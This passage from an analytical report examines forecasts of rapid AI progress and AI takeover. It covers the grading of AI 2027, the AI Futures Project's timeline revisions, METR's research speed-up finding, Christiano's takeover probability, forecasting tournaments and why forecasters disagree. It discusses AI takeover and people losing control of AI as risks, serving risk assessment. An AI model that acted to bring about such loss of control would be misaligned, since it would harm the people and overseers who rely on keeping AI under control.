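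Anthropic's draft bill makes the charge more credible. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the leaked draft was weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The waiting period, by contrast, would hold back the leading company most, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. Whatever Amodei's motives, lawmakers can judge each rule by what it would do, and the three bills in Congress are not Anthropic's.

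Other opponents worry about the harm a slowdown would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay of several years could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. People who favour a long pause have to argue that the reduction in risk outweighs both harms, and that depends heavily on how likely they think a takeover is.

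Timing is another difficulty. A pause that begins too early uses up political support while models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but a late one may not work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore favors limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but he expects governments to try some kind of pacing soon. He warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details first.

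## How forecasters turn the evidence into probabilities

A forecast of a rapid takeover combines measured trends, a disputed theory of automated research, and guesses about what AI systems and governments will do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecast dates, its reasons for changing them, and grades for its past predictions, so readers can see how new evidence changes its forecasts.

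### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by pace, where 50% means that a measure rose half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, which they considered a worse guide. New data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, about the same increase that switching averages would have made in February. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

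The individual results were uneven. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizons at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the *AI 2027* team's 2025 model. The pace was only 66% of that shown in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

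The speed-up that AI gives to research was well behind the scenario's forecast. At the end of 2025, it was roughly at the level the scenario had given for the start, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

If progress ran at 60% of the scenario's pace rather than 75%, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in early 2028 instead of mid-2027.

### Longer, then shorter

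The AI Futures Project's forecast dates at first moved later. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared. It moved to 2033 by July 2025, after corrections to the group's model and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down, and to 2035 by November, after early results from a new model. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding, published in December, was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

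The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, both men concluded from the results that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

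Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that change moves the AC's arrival about six months earlier. A substantial part of his revision therefore came from his judgment of one model, which is reasonable evidence but hard for others to check.

For August, the group added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

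months until the AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift is 2 now, will be 20 at the AC, and has a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, the AC would arrive in 21 months, in May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would arrive in November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but a current uplift of only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of developers, it would arrive in spring 2029.

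The three methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts became only slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues published these ranges for the AC, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
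| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by five months on the earliest plausible dates for the AC and by forty years on the latest. They mostly agree that it could come very soon, but Lifland takes the possibility of a decades-long delay much more seriously.

### The November jump

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. In November, everyone on the team expected it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate when the SAR would arrive:

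| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
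| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives the later date when it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The index method gives December if staff have estimated their uplift correctly, and July if AI provided no meaningful automation a year earlier. The February date comes from runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

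Several of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which could make their forecasts of progress too slow. The forecast based on staff estimates could also be too fast, because people may overstate how much AI helps them.

METR's finding contradicted the assumption that AI would not speed up research much before it fully automated coding. That assumption had lengthened the forecast a year earlier. In February, the research speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*, but in November the team calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

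Even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A forecaster who sees such an unlikely result can doubt the model or the measurement. Suppose METR's report had a 50% chance of pointing to this speed-up if it was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. A forecaster who fully trusted the model and started at 4% would then put the chance that the speed-up was real at 17%. A forecaster who had kept a 20% chance that the model was wrong, and thought a speed-up this large had a 40% chance in that case, would have started at 11% and ended at 39%.

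These inputs are invented, but they show why a forecaster should allow for the chance that a model is wrong. The February date doesn't account for possible errors in METR's figures. The team's overall forecast also uses the other methods, though most of those rely on evidence from Anthropic too.

### Individual forecasts and their conditions

Other forecasters also changed their views in November, but many of their numbers refer to different events.

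| Forecaster | Event | By | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | No slowdown | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | None | About 10% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | End of 2028 | None stated | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | End of 2028 | None stated | About 20% |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | End of 2027 | None stated | Somewhat under 50% |

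Only one row is a probability of takeover. The others concern capability alone.

Christiano gave Patel both figures in the same interview, but the 33% assumes no slowdown and the 10% does not. Dividing the 10% by the 33%, which gives 30%, therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks superintelligence is to lead to a takeover. For example, if he thought there was a 40% chance that developers would slow down enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, its overall probability would be 20%. A 10% risk of takeover would then mean that half of the cases with superintelligence ended in one. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can, but that figure has no one-year deadline.

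Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano had said a week earlier that the risk of takeover within three years was high. He cited METR's report and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, said they differed mainly on how likely a software intelligence explosion was. He put it at 10–20% over the next three years because he didn't think the evidence was strong enough for more. Kokotajlo thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress would probably then speed up a lot. Both thought the gap between their probabilities was fairly small, and that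 even Erdil's figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is compatible with his 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. If an explosion would bring full automation by 2040, the other 80% of cases need only about a 38% chance of reaching it by then, through slower routes, for the total to be 50%.

They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo said people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, but he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then.

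Their predictions for 2027 are easier to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He considers a loss of control during 2027 realistic but unlikely. He complains that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

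This criticism follows from how probabilities work. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find a doubled pace, and would give the SAR a 50% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their forecast should already be 38%, the weighted average of the two, before the report appears. A forecaster who had good reasons to distrust the companies' own accounts could still be justified in making a large revision if METR confirmed the doubled pace.

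### Surveys, tournaments and panels

Combining many people's forecasts can cancel out individual mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes most of them share. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and subject experts spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups still disagreed substantially at the end, as Sarma and colleagues note in their April 2026 review of forecasting methods. These figures exclude any takeover that people would survive.

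In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions from the tournament it had run. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did win gold. Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

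A single event is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about extinction. The scoring is therefore a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low expectations for AI capabilities, but it does not show which group's estimate of catastrophic risk is more accurate.

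More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared the panel's forecasts and others with 18 months of results. Most participants expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they had $100 billion by July.

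The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. Experts on the 2025 panel had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

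Todd, who was on the panel, also underestimated progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that it would have worked well to assume their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true.

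Forecasters did better on other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in another survey with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points, but on SWE-bench Verified they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Recent misses therefore support faster forecasts for coding and mathematics more than for the whole economy.

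Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting platforms have to define AGI by checkable tests, which tend to be easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI, so their dates may be too early. Researchers' estimates in surveys moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Older reviews found that experts tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, and 2047 was 24 years away when that survey was taken.

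Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared AI training with the computing power of the human brain, gave a median date of about 2050. Similar models with newer data give dates around 2030, but modest changes to their assumptions about the brain can move the result by decades.

### Why they disagree

Forecasters can disagree even when they accept the same facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% had incompatible conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from beliefs about what causes what and what will happen next, and rarely from current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the state of the technology but not on how fast it would improve or whether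 people could recover from a failure.

The use of AI in research is another example. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes how some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Different starting probabilities explain part of this, because forecasters can agree on the strength of new evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose Kokotajlo had started with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Erdil with 5%. If both then saw evidence that was four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't, they would end at 50% and 17%, close to their present views.

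Forecasters also give different weight to models. In August, Kokotajlo mostly accepted his model's output. Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. He had done the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028, and by August he thought his own date looked better. Halstead considered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. These adjustments rely on judgment, but so does using a model's output unchanged, because that assumes the model leaves out nothing important.

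Several forecasts that agree can provide much less evidence than they seem to. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods had given nearly the same date "independently". But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. If n methods have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, compared with that of a single method, is

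√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging six independent methods would reduce the error to 41% of a single method's. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be 91%, so the other five methods would add little. Nobody has measured the correlation among the November methods, but several depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's study of Anthropic, so the correlation is probably high.

The same problem affects forecasters who listen to one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), Olle Häggström cites Christiano's interview as a reason for shortening his own timelines. METR's report had influenced Christiano and was also the main reason for the AI Futures Project's revision. Someone who counts these as three separate signs of danger counts METR's report three times. Deferring to well-informed people is often sensible, but it also spreads any mistakes they make.

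Forecasts also depend on who chooses to make them, since people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to spend years studying when it will happen. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. They also warn that the companies investing the most in AI often predict the fastest progress, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated research soon, reasoning that finding none would have been strong evidence against it. That inference is fair, but the existence of such researchers is weak evidence because a large field will nearly always contain some people who expect a breakthrough.

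Forecasters don't all see the same data. Outsiders can only guess the size of recent training runs, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he spoke as a private citizen. Their colleagues may know things that would change an outsider's forecast, and outsiders can't tell how much either man's estimate depends on information he can't share.
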